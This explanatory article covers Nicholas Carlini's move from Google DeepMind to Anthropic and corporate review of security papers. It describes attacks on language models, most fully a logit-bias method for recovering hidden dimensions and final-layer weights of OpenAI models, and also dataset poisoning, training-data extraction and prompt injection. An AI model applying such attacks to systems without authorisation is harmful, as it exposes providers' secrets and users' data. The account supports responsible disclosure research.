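# Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and the limits on publishing security research

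## Carlini's research and how a security paper gets out of a company

Nicholas Carlini is a computer scientist who studies machine-learning systems by attacking them. After seven years at Google, he announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, for Anthropic, the rival firm that makes the Claude models. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving mainly because DeepMind's leadership had made it too hard to get security and privacy papers approved.

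Publication review is the set of approvals a company requires before an employee may release a paper. Google wanted two weeks for it in 2020, according to an email from its research head Jeff Dean that a forum user quoted in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Outsiders rarely learn how a particular review went, but Carlini has publicly described much of the bargaining that had to happen before one of his papers could be released.

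Carlini earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018. As a student he spent a couple of summers at Matasano Security, testing other people's software for security flaws. He began the doctorate in conventional computer security and switched to machine learning in 2016 because so few people had worked on attacking it, as he recalled in *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. His thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), includes a defence. He told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he needed one to graduate and did not enjoy writing it.

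Carlini went from Berkeley to Google Brain, Google's AI research group at the time. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and he stayed on. Nearly all of his work consists of attacks. His personal website from the DeepMind years lists six best-paper awards from leading security and machine-learning conferences.

### Why the results embarrass people

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can attack machine-learning systems and whether defences hold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An attacker might alter an input so that a model misreads it (making a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, for example), or plant bad data where a model will train on it. Other attacks extract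 private information, either the training data or parts of the model itself.

Carlini has done all of these. He and his co-authors bought expired web domains that popular image datasets still pointed to, which gave them control of about 0.01% of each dataset. They also got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of items from its training data, including personal details.

A successful paper in this field shows that somebody's product leaks or that somebody's published defence does not work. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) refutes a paper that a top security conference had just accepted. The researchers claimed that their image classifier stayed over 60% accurate on handwritten digits even when an attacker could shift every pixel by half of its full range. But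 an attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square, and with ten possible digits no classifier can then beat 10%. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the accuracy fell to zero. The researchers sent two fixes, one after the other, and he broke both. Several people he respected had tried to talk him out of publishing the post, and he wrote that he knew it would win him no friends.

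Developers sometimes respond when Carlini attacks their tools. Glaze is a tool from the University of Chicago that alters artists' pictures so that image generators cannot learn their style. When Carlini and three co-authors published an attack on it and similar tools, the Glaze team replied that the damage varied a lot between styles and artists, and that a newer version protected better. They also conceded that the attackers' code gave cleaner images than the team's first attempt to reproduce it.

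For a researcher employed by a company, breaking a commercial system raises different problems from breaking an academic defence, which annoys academics. Carlini told Latent Space that the field had spent years on hypothetical attackers because nobody was using the technology, and that once people were using it, his group deliberately looked for flaws in real systems. Only a few companies run the largest models, so a Google researcher who attacks them will end up attacking either Google or one of its competitors. The paper that best shows what this involves describes attacks on both.

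### Stealing one layer of a production model

Model stealing means recovering part of a private model by sending it queries and studying the answers. In 2020, Carlini and two colleagues showed how to copy a small neural network almost exactly, but under conditions that no commercial service meets. The later paper started instead from what the big providers let their customers do.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited a fact about how language models end. For a prompt *p* the model computes a list of *h* numbers, *g(p)*, and a last layer, the matrix *W*, turns that list into one score for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary:

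scores = *W* · *g(p)*

The vocabulary is far larger than *h*, the "hidden dimension". GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, while *h* in Meta's LLaMA models runs from 4,096 to 8,192. So the roughly 100,000 scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Anyone who collects more than *h* sets of scores can find *h* by counting those directions. The same calculation yields *W*, up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

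No provider gave customers the full set of scores. But OpenAI and Google let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (a setting called logit bias) and see the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. An attacker could combine the two to work out the full scores. The team first tested the underlying method on six open models, whose hidden dimensions are public. The method's estimate was within one of the listed figure for five of them. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions but, the team found, effectively uses only 757.

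Then they needed permission to try it on a real product. Carlini told Latent Space that he wrote to Google's lawyers to say he would like to steal OpenAI's models, and they replied "under no circumstances". He asked what would happen if OpenAI agreed, and they said that would be fine. People he knew at OpenAI were willing as long as he deleted the data afterwards, and he asked for OpenAI's general counsel to put the agreement in writing. The two companies' lawyers talked, everyone approved, and the team ran the attack.

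Carlini told this as a funny story, so the actual steps were probably less tidy than he made them sound. Google's lawyers were deciding whether to allow an experiment in which an employee would take a competitor's secrets with the competitor's consent. Carlini did not say what happened when the finished manuscript went through publication review.

The results cover five OpenAI models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
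|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right, and Carlini later said that he had sent the company its own stolen weights to check. The team had recovered only a small part of each model. Carlini and his colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer and no immediate practical harm in losing the last one. They argued that the result mattered because nobody had taken an exact piece of a deployed language model before. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

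The table includes no Google model. PaLM-2, which Google was then offering to customers, had the same weakness, and the abstract names it alongside ChatGPT. The authors write that the five OpenAI models were the only production models they could get advance permission for. They don't say whether they asked Google, where most of them worked, or what the answer was. One author worked at OpenAI, which may have helped them get its permission.

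A companion web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The authors had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. They built a proof of concept in November, and in December they warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, plus several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They gave the providers 90 days. Google then changed its service, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

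After OpenAI's fix, developers can still use logit bias to push a model towards or away from a word, but the log probabilities they get back no longer reflect the push. One developer reported in a forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that working code had broken, and traced the failure to 3 March. In January 2025 Carlini joked on Security Cryptography Whatever that he had "killed" logit bias, but OpenAI still documents the setting for the models that support it. The attack also remains possible, though the fix made it roughly ten times more expensive.

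Carlini was still pleased with it, because it was one of the first times a company had made an AI product less useful in response to an attack from his field. He told Latent Space that GPT-4 would have been much the same if adversarial machine learning had never existed, whereas past attacks have changed how engineers design processors and databases.

### Four reasons to hold a paper back

A company can delay or block a paper like this one for several reasons, which protect different people and stop applying at different times.

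Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected parties about a flaw first, and publishing after they have had a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days. It protects the company with the flaw and its customers, and everyone knows the end date from the start. The model-stealing paper followed this process, and Google was one of the companies its own researchers had to warn. According to the paper's timeline, both Google and OpenAI made their changes only after the 90 days were up, which supports having a deadline.

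Withholding for safety means keeping a result or method private to protect people from attackers who could use it. It may end when a defence exists or somebody else publishes the same thing, or it may never end. Companies can also withhold a whole model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers in April 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. The model-stealing team withheld much less. For the three newer models, it measured the size but chose not to extract the layer, to keep the weights secure.

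Carlini and colleagues also make the standard argument against secrecy, that a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it and malicious people are likely to find the simple ones. They had some evidence for this, because another team had found the same flaw independently. That team's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, put the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries. Carlini's team had left out the hidden dimension because OpenAI asked them to.

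OpenAI's reason for wanting it left out is less clear. A commercial embargo delays publication so that competitors cannot use a result yet. It ends after a set period or when the company decides that the result no longer matters commercially, as with the embargo that journalists reported at Google DeepMind in 2025. Nothing in the record suggests that Google held the model-stealing paper back to keep an advantage. The paper gave the sizes of the three older models partly because OpenAI had retired them and disclosure could do no harm, which implies that disclosure could harm a model still on sale. That harm could be to the model's security or to OpenAI's business. OpenAI had given both reasons for keeping quiet about GPT-4, and a model's width is useful to both attackers and competitors. If OpenAI's motive was commercial, Google's researchers were keeping a rival's secret with no end date.

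Reputational review means blocking or rewording a paper because of how it makes the company or a rival look. It has no set end date and lasts until the authors accept the changes or give up. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes a case in which company reviewers asked for softer wording about Google Translate's mistakes, and the authors made the change. Another paper, on AI systems that leak personal data, took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. That description fits the GPT-2 work Carlini was doing then, though the match is an inference.

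It is not known whether anyone reworded the model-stealing paper for the sake of appearances. The paper was awkward for both companies, and its published abstract named them both. Carlini mentioned no such edits when he told the story to Latent Space, but he still worked for Google at the time.

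## What Carlini said on leaving and why Anthropic was the choice

Carlini complained about wording as he was leaving DeepMind. His post of 5 March 2025 combines a much shortened version of a document he had sent his colleagues to explain why he was leaving with a new section about what he would do next. He called joining Google Brain in 2018 "a dream job" because he knew of no better place to do open research on the problems he thought mattered most. By 2025 he no longer believed that DeepMind, and its leadership in particular, supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do.

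### Two beliefs about publishing

Carlini traced the disagreement to two beliefs that, by his account, DeepMind's leadership did not share. One is that the science of security and of flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". He argued that researchers need to share what they find, mainly because they still have a lot to learn about how these systems fail and may not have long to learn it. He also doubts that any one organisation can do it alone.

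"By default" allows exceptions, and Carlini has made some. For instance, his model-stealing team kept the sizes of two OpenAI models secret. The default determines who has to make the case. If security papers are open by default, a paper is published unless a reviewer gives a reason to hold it back. If they are closed by default, the author has to persuade every reviewer, and any one of them can stop the paper by not getting round to it. Carlini's belief is also fairly narrow, covering security and flaws. He did not ask DeepMind to publish how it trains its models.

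The usual objection is that attackers read papers too. Carlini didn't address this in the post, though he had argued in his model-stealing paper that malicious people will find simple flaws anyway. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode from his last months at DeepMind, he said researchers should show how easy attacks are because the people who already know "are not going to write the papers". That is a good argument for publishing easy attacks, but a weaker one for publishing a flaw that is hard to find and that nobody knows how to fix. The post contains no rule for such cases.

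Carlini also believes that researchers should write scientific papers for scientists, "without the puff of a PR release" and without the hedging of a legal brief. He added that writing what is true is not always the same as writing what people wish were true. This complaint is about the wording of papers that do get published, whose readers can't tell which sentences were softened at a reviewer's request. He seems to have had in mind edits like the softened passage about Google Translate that Reuters described in 2020.

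Publicity staff want the company to look good, while lawyers have the more legitimate worry that a plain statement such as "this product leaks personal data" will turn up later in a lawsuit. Scientists also hedge, because their results hold only under certain conditions. Readers can't tell whether a scientist or a lawyer put "may" in a published sentence, which is a good reason to keep lawyers' hedges out of papers where possible.

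### Whom he blamed

Carlini said approvals had become much harder to get "over the past several years" because the leadership did not share his two beliefs. He described Brain's merger into DeepMind as the most important change since he joined. The merger probably made an existing problem worse, since it was only about two years old when he wrote, and Google had already added extra review for sensitive topics in 2020, when he was still at Brain.

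In a footnote, Carlini wrote that his disagreements were specifically with DeepMind's leadership, and that his colleagues and day-to-day managers were "fantastic" and had backed him in every way they could. He named nobody. If he was right, support from the people who knew his research best wasn't enough, because leadership made the decisions that mattered. He also wrote that he had fought hard over these disagreements for several years, and that he hoped those who stayed would keep pushing.

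Carlini gave two rather different accounts of how serious the problem was. In one paragraph he had an "otherwise-fantastic job" and found it "mildly annoying" that the leadership would not let him do what he considered ideal. A little further on, he no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important. He was probably playing the problem down in the first passage, where he also acknowledges how lucky he is to be able to quit while other people in technology struggle to find work. He had argued about the issue for years and then left over it, so he was more than mildly annoyed.

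### How a good publication record hid the problem

Carlini expected outsiders to be surprised, because he might seem to have been "publishing just fine". Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had counted 21 papers from 2024 alone on Carlini's Google Scholar page. But Carlini said in the post that he had managed to write his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

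He didn't say how he forced his way through. He may have argued with reviewers until they gave in, or he may have skipped required steps. Elsewhere in the post he wrote about the difficulty of getting papers approved, which suggests that he usually got approval in the end. The one episode he has described in detail, his bargaining with Google's lawyers over attacking OpenAI's models, also fits the idea that he argued until reviewers gave in. But that bargaining was about permission to run an experiment, and "regardless of what the rules say" would be a strong way to describe patient bargaining.

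Either way, the claim is a reason to be cautious about judging a laboratory's openness by counting its papers. The count leaves out papers that researchers abandoned or never started because they expected a fight. It also doesn't distinguish a paper that took two weeks to approve from one that took six months of arguing. A laboratory could make publishing steadily harder and show no drop in output until its most stubborn researchers got tired and left.

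Trouble would have been especially slow to show in the number of papers Carlini published. He told Cognitive Revolution that he considered perhaps three of the year's papers his own, meaning that he had run the experiments and could account for every sentence. On many of the others he worked more like a professor with graduate students, attending weekly meetings, directing some of the experiments and helping with the writing. If reviewers had blocked one of his three, he would have lost a third of his own work for the year, but an outsider would have seen only that he published 20 papers instead of 21.

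The same reasoning suggests that the rules constrained less prominent colleagues more. Carlini had won several best-paper awards and could work elsewhere. A new employee who ignored the rules would risk losing their job, and would more likely drop the paper or pick a topic that worried nobody. Carlini did not make this claim in the post, but he called it a huge privilege to dictate the terms of his own employment, and wrote that people with this privilege have a responsibility to use it. If junior researchers were quietly giving up on papers, hardly anyone outside the company would notice, because nobody was expecting papers from them. His departure may also have made things harder for colleagues who had relied on him to push back against the rules.

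Carlini's account is about security and privacy papers, so it is limited evidence of how freely the rest of DeepMind could publish. He attacks products that companies sell, which gives reviewers more cause to worry than most research does. A DeepMind scientist who works on weather forecasting may never have had this trouble.

### Three options and a one-year plan

Carlini spent several months deciding what to do next. He considered joining Anthropic or founding a nonprofit for security research, for which he had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He also thought briefly about applying for a university post.

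Carlini chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could affect their design before customers get them. But working inside a company doesn't guarantee that influence. Even when he was at Google, his team had to send the company the same warning about the model-stealing flaw that it sent Google's competitors.

He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, and that universities and nonprofits need skills he didn't feel he had. Although he had just helped with many other people's papers, he said in the podcast interview that he tries to keep at least half his time for papers where he drives the technical work himself. One example was breaking the image-classifier defence from the 2024 IEEE conference, which took him an hour or two. For a paper on "unfinetunable" models, which anyone can download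 but which their makers have tried to protect against retraining for harmful purposes, students carried out the attacks and he advised them. He accepted that advising can be efficient, since an experienced researcher's comments can save a doctoral student a lot of time, and he thought this was why people become professors. But he believed that his own papers were good largely because he is good at building things.

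Finally, a job at Anthropic was easy to leave. If it went badly, he could quit after two months and nobody else would be worse off. With a nonprofit or a university post, he would have felt obliged to stay at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

All three reasons favour a company over a university or a nonprofit, but they don't favour Anthropic over any other company that trains large models. The first two were equally good reasons to stay at DeepMind. Carlini didn't mention any other company as an option, nor did he mention pay, which can differ greatly between a university and an AI company.

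Carlini committed to only one year because he thought the future was changing too fast to realistically promise more. After that he might go independent, move to a university or stay. He did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, within two or three years, but said he would rethink his plans if it began to look possible. Two weeks later he published an essay on the subject. Willison (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, picked out very wide error bars as its key message. Carlini would not have been surprised if language models beat human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they improved at an ordinary, gradual pace. Given this uncertainty, a job he could quit made more sense than founding an organisation. He stayed longer than the year he had planned. Risky Business' *Feature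 Interview* (2026), a podcast episode from that April, introduces him as Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini.

### "Another research lab?"

Carlini raised the objection that he was joining another company just after saying that a large one had got in the way of his research. He replied that a company "doesn't want anything", and that what matters is what its people want and what its processes make easy or hard.

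Carlini had spent well over twenty hours talking to staff at every level of Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and they consistently told him that they wanted to make the whole field safer. They presumably hoped to hire him, so they had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. It helps that he talked to junior staff, who are more likely to let slip how things really work, and it helps more that he talked to the co-founders, because he had attributed the trouble at DeepMind to its leadership.

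Carlini said much less about processes. He wrote that Anthropic seemed to have the right ones in place, but he didn't describe any or name a paper that Anthropic had released and DeepMind would have stopped. By his own test this is a serious gap, because his colleagues and direct managers at DeepMind had wanted what he wanted and approvals still got harder.

As far as Carlini could tell, Anthropic shared his view of what to publish. The company treats training the best models and designing products as business and keeps that work private, but it publishes safety work as research because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He thought safety should not be a competitive advantage. He also accepted that some security staff should spend their time building known good practices into products and need not publish.

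This division works well at the extremes. Nobody needs a company's product plans to defend a model, and an attack that works on every company's models is clearly research. Carlini's papers tend to fall in between. The hidden dimensions in the model-stealing paper were both security findings and product details, and extracting training data from a model reveals something about what the company trained it on. Someone has to decide which side of the line such a paper falls on, so two companies with the same philosophy could treat the same paper differently. Carlini did not say who decides at Anthropic.

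In a footnote, Carlini wrote that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He didn't say what they were or whether he had them in writing. The assurances help explain his move, since he had more to rely on than general goodwill. But they also mean that his freedom to publish at Anthropic would be weak evidence that others there could publish as freely. His publication record at DeepMind was weak evidence for the same kind of conclusion, because he got papers out by pushing harder than most people could.

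Carlini asked himself whether he trusted Anthropic completely and answered "Absolutely not". He advised readers never to trust a company completely. His main protection was that he could leave again, and Anthropic had reason to take that possibility seriously because it had just seen him leave DeepMind publicly.

### What he left out, and how others read the post

The post gives only Carlini's side of the dispute. He told his colleagues more, including how he thought DeepMind could improve its process, but he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the specifics of his internal complaints. Outsiders therefore have no blocked paper, rule or date to check. They can't tell how often reviewers objected to his work, or whether the reviewers were protecting users, business secrets or the company's image. A reader can reasonably believe that a well-informed researcher found the process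 bad enough to leave, but still not know whether DeepMind had good reasons for particular decisions.

Carlini said he held back because of his own judgement about the public interest. Google staff may face other constraints. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered researchers who wanted release from their non-disclosure agreements. It is unknown whether any such agreement affected what Carlini wrote.

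Simon Willison linked to the post on his blog the same day. In a short note, he attributed Carlini's move partly to frustration with the friction of publishing after the merger. "Partly" is fair, since much of the post is about the attractions of the new job. But Willison was summarising the post and added no evidence of his own about DeepMind. He is also an admirer of Carlini, whom he called a "blog favorite" in June 2026.

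CSPaper's *What DeepMind’s 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech’s AI Future* later listed researchers leaving among the reported embargo's consequences for Google, and cited Carlini as an example. Carlini never mentioned an embargo. The connection is plausible because a fixed delay would conflict with his belief in openness by default, but his complaint about publicity gloss and legal hedging would apply even to a paper DeepMind released without delay.

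## How Google DeepMind tightened its review of papers

Google was already delaying papers for commercial reasons two years before Carlini left. In early 2023, Jeff Dean, Google's research head, told staff that the company would share papers only after their findings had gone into products, the Washington Post reported that May. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and Google had declared an internal "code red" because it feared for its search business. Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the merger to speed up the company's progress in AI, and that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would run the combined group.

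Dean later described a looser practice on the record, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a month before Carlini's post. He said that Google might never publish the techniques it considers "super critical". It puts others into products first, as it did with low-light photography on its Pixel phones, and then decides whether to publish a full paper or a "lightweight discussion" that leaves out some details. It publishes the rest. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), said in the same interview that Google now publishes "a little less".

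Both men were talking about ways to build things. A product-first rule makes sense for a camera technique, but it is hard to apply to a security flaw because a flaw has no use in a product.

### The April 2025 report

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made research harder to publish. Its sources were seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described an embargo on generative-AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic". Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) gives the delay as a fixed six months, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives it as up to six months. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish anything.

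The scientists said that DeepMind had stopped some work completely. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* highlighted both cases in the report. One paper showed Google's Gemini models in a poor light, and the other described weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, DeepMind blocked work like the ChatGPT paper to avoid looking "hostile". Competition with OpenAI can't explain both decisions, because a company that only wanted to beat its rival would have been happy to publish that paper.

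According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company. It added that it publishes work on vulnerabilities and follows responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure.

The model-stealing paper supports this reply, since Google let its employees publish an attack on ChatGPT in March 2024 after they warned OpenAI. But the reply doesn't really answer the allegation, because a paper can still look hostile when the 90-day disclosure period ends. DeepMind could have followed its disclosure policy every time and still blocked a paper to preserve good relations.

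DeepMind does publish on weaknesses in its own products. Seven weeks after the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind (2025) described how it uses automated tools to constantly attack Gemini with indirect prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. DeepMind released a white paper with the details and called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family so far. This shows that it will publish on Gemini's flaws when it can also report progress in fixing them, but a paper describing a successful attack on Gemini and no defence would be a better test of its openness.

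Google's totals are less informative because they cover much more than attacks on products. Google (2025) counted more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety in a February 2025 progress report.

### Which rules affect security papers

The reported rules serve different purposes, and some of them would hardly touch a researcher like Carlini.

| Reported rule or decision | Reason for it | Effect on security research |
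|---|---|---|
| Products first, papers afterwards (2023) | Commercial embargo | Small for attacks, larger for new defences |
| Six-month wait for "strategic" generative-AI papers | Commercial embargo | Only if the paper reveals how Gemini works |
| Several approvals for each paper | Depends on the reviewer | Affects every paper |
| Blocking a paper unfavourable to Gemini | Reputational review | Affects any successful attack on Gemini |
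| Blocking a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses | Reputational review | Affects attacks on competitors' models |
| Warning the company with the flaw first | Coordinated disclosure | Affects most attacks, for a fixed time |

The embargo got most of the headlines, but it probably mattered least to security researchers. Six months is only about twice the usual disclosure period, and a slightly longer delay does little harm to a paper that already has to wait for a fix. The two blocked papers are more serious, because if reviewers objected to papers that embarrassed either Google or OpenAI, they had a reason to object to most of what a group like Carlini's could produce.

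The table does not list safety as a reason for withholding papers. The complaints in accounts of the report were about business and appearances, and nobody complained that DeepMind had kept an attack secret because criminals might use it. Perhaps DeepMind did this too and its scientists thought it reasonable. Safety is the easiest reason to defend for keeping a security paper private.

### Carlini's complaint in 2021

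According to both the Financial Times report and Carlini's post, approvals had become harder to get and management was responsible. ITdaily adds that some researchers left DeepMind directly because of the restrictions.

The newspaper's report is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it appeared four weeks after the post, and Carlini or his close colleagues could have been among the seven scientists. If so, the newspaper was partly repeating a complaint that was already public. The blocked ChatGPT paper sounds like something Carlini would write, but no published account identifies it as his, and other people at Google worked on the same kind of attack.

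Better evidence comes from an email of about 1,200 words that Carlini sent to hundreds of colleagues four years earlier, on 8 February 2021, which Reuters quotes in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. He called the Google lawyers' edits to the paper on extracting training data from GPT-2 "deeply insidious". The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also made the authors delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted material. This was also the paper behind the 100 emails. Dave and Dastin had reported for Reuters that the authors also removed a warning in an earlier draft that such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law.

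Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but that the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That may be true of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it is a poor explanation for "concerns", an ordinary word that scientists use all the time. Google was training its own models on text from the web, so its lawyers also had an obvious interest in keeping its employees from writing that such models leak copyrighted text.

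These edits came out of the "sensitive topics" review that Google had set up in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services. When researchers wrote a paper on systems that recommend content, a senior manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. After protests, Dean told staff in February 2021 that the review "is and was confusing", and Google began testing a questionnaire to sort papers by risk. Executives said that most papers would need no extra vetting.

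The email makes Carlini's 2025 account more believable, because it shows that he objected to legal hedging long before he had a reason to favor a new employer. It also complicates his choice of whom to blame, since in 2021 Brain was still part of Google Research, under Dean, and DeepMind was a separate group with no say over his papers.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Google had a good commercial reason to publish less about how it builds models. It published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. Google used the design to improve its search engine in 2019, but ChatGPT still surprised the company. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats what a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...". Shazeer was less regretful. He told Patel that AI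 is not "a fixed pie" and that it was nice the Transformer "has got around", though he was glad Google was doing well too.

This argument is much weaker for security flaws. Learning that Gemini leaks its training data would help a competitor build a product far less than learning about a new model design would. The competitor could tell Gemini's customers about the leak, which would also cost Google money, but only by hurting its reputation. A company that blocks papers to prevent that is doing reputational review, even if it calls the policy something else.

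Critics argue first that the tighter review harms researchers' careers. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", ITdaily reported. Researchers use papers to show other employers what they can do, so someone whose best work is held up in review has little to show.

They also argue that the whole field loses results. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release anything like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily. Her company builds AI for scientists and benefits from other people's open research, so she has an interest in openness. AlphaFold is a weak example, because the reported embargo was for generative-AI papers that might help competitors. Security research is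 a better example, because when a team finds a flaw that several companies' models share, as Carlini's team did with logit bias, delaying publication leaves the other companies exposed for longer unless somebody warns them privately.

### DeepMind in 2026

The people in charge have since changed. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis, who ran DeepMind when Carlini resigned, stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean, who announced the 2023 policy, left Google to found the company Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor.

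There is no sign that publishing has become easier as a result. Two people told Albergotti (2026), for *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that Hassabis had been handing over responsibilities for at least a year and that nobody forced him out. Google had already promoted Kavukcuoglu in June 2025 to lead AI-powered product development, Reuters reported in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and by July 2026 it had moved most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper to other projects. Google says DeepMind will keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

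None of this coverage describes a newer rule for papers, and Nolan still relied on the Financial Times report when she wrote about DeepMind's publication policy in August 2026. That autumn, staff were fighting a restriction on speech in general. Some researchers in Britain objected to a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google had dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google also said that it does not apply the clause to former employees. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that one employee thought the clause existed "to basically intimidate people" even if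 no court would enforce it. The clause does not stop anyone from submitting a paper, but it would give DeepMind staff a good reason to talk to newspapers anonymously, and that makes reports like the one from April 2025 harder to check.

Many people left DeepMind in 2026, and most of the reasons they gave had nothing to do with papers. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers choosing an employer weigh money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI were about to go public, which made their stock especially attractive. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned that month over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini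 on classified networks. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), another DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for long periods and said that people were burning out.

Carlini's move has also become common. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other employer. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. It also coincided with rivals' huge pay offers and Google's trouble keeping up in AI. The five current and former employees who explained the recent departures to Nolan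 blamed those two factors and low morale, and did not list publication rules among the causes.

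## What Anthropic has published and withheld since Carlini joined

Carlini expected Anthropic to publish its safety research and keep only its business work private. He was still there in June 2026, past his planned year. Willison (2026) noted, citing Axios, that on 15 June Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees due to meet the US Commerce Department, during a dispute over export controls that had taken some of the company's models offline. Carlini presumably found Anthropic's rules tolerable, though the company's planned stock-market listing may also have given him a reason to stay.

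### Carlini's work at Anthropic

| Date | Work | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper with co-authors from several companies | Attackers who adapted to each defence beat 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time |
| November 2025 | *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay | Malware could use a language model to search each victim's files for blackmail material |
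| 5 February 2026 | An experiment in which a team of Claudes wrote a C compiler, the program that turns C code into machine instructions | The compiler works, but it is a long way from professional quality |
| February 2026 | A team report on flaws in open-source software | Claude found about 500 flaws that the software's makers didn't know about |
| March and April 2026 | A talk at the Unprompted security conference and two podcast interviews | Finding serious flaws with Claude now takes very little effort |

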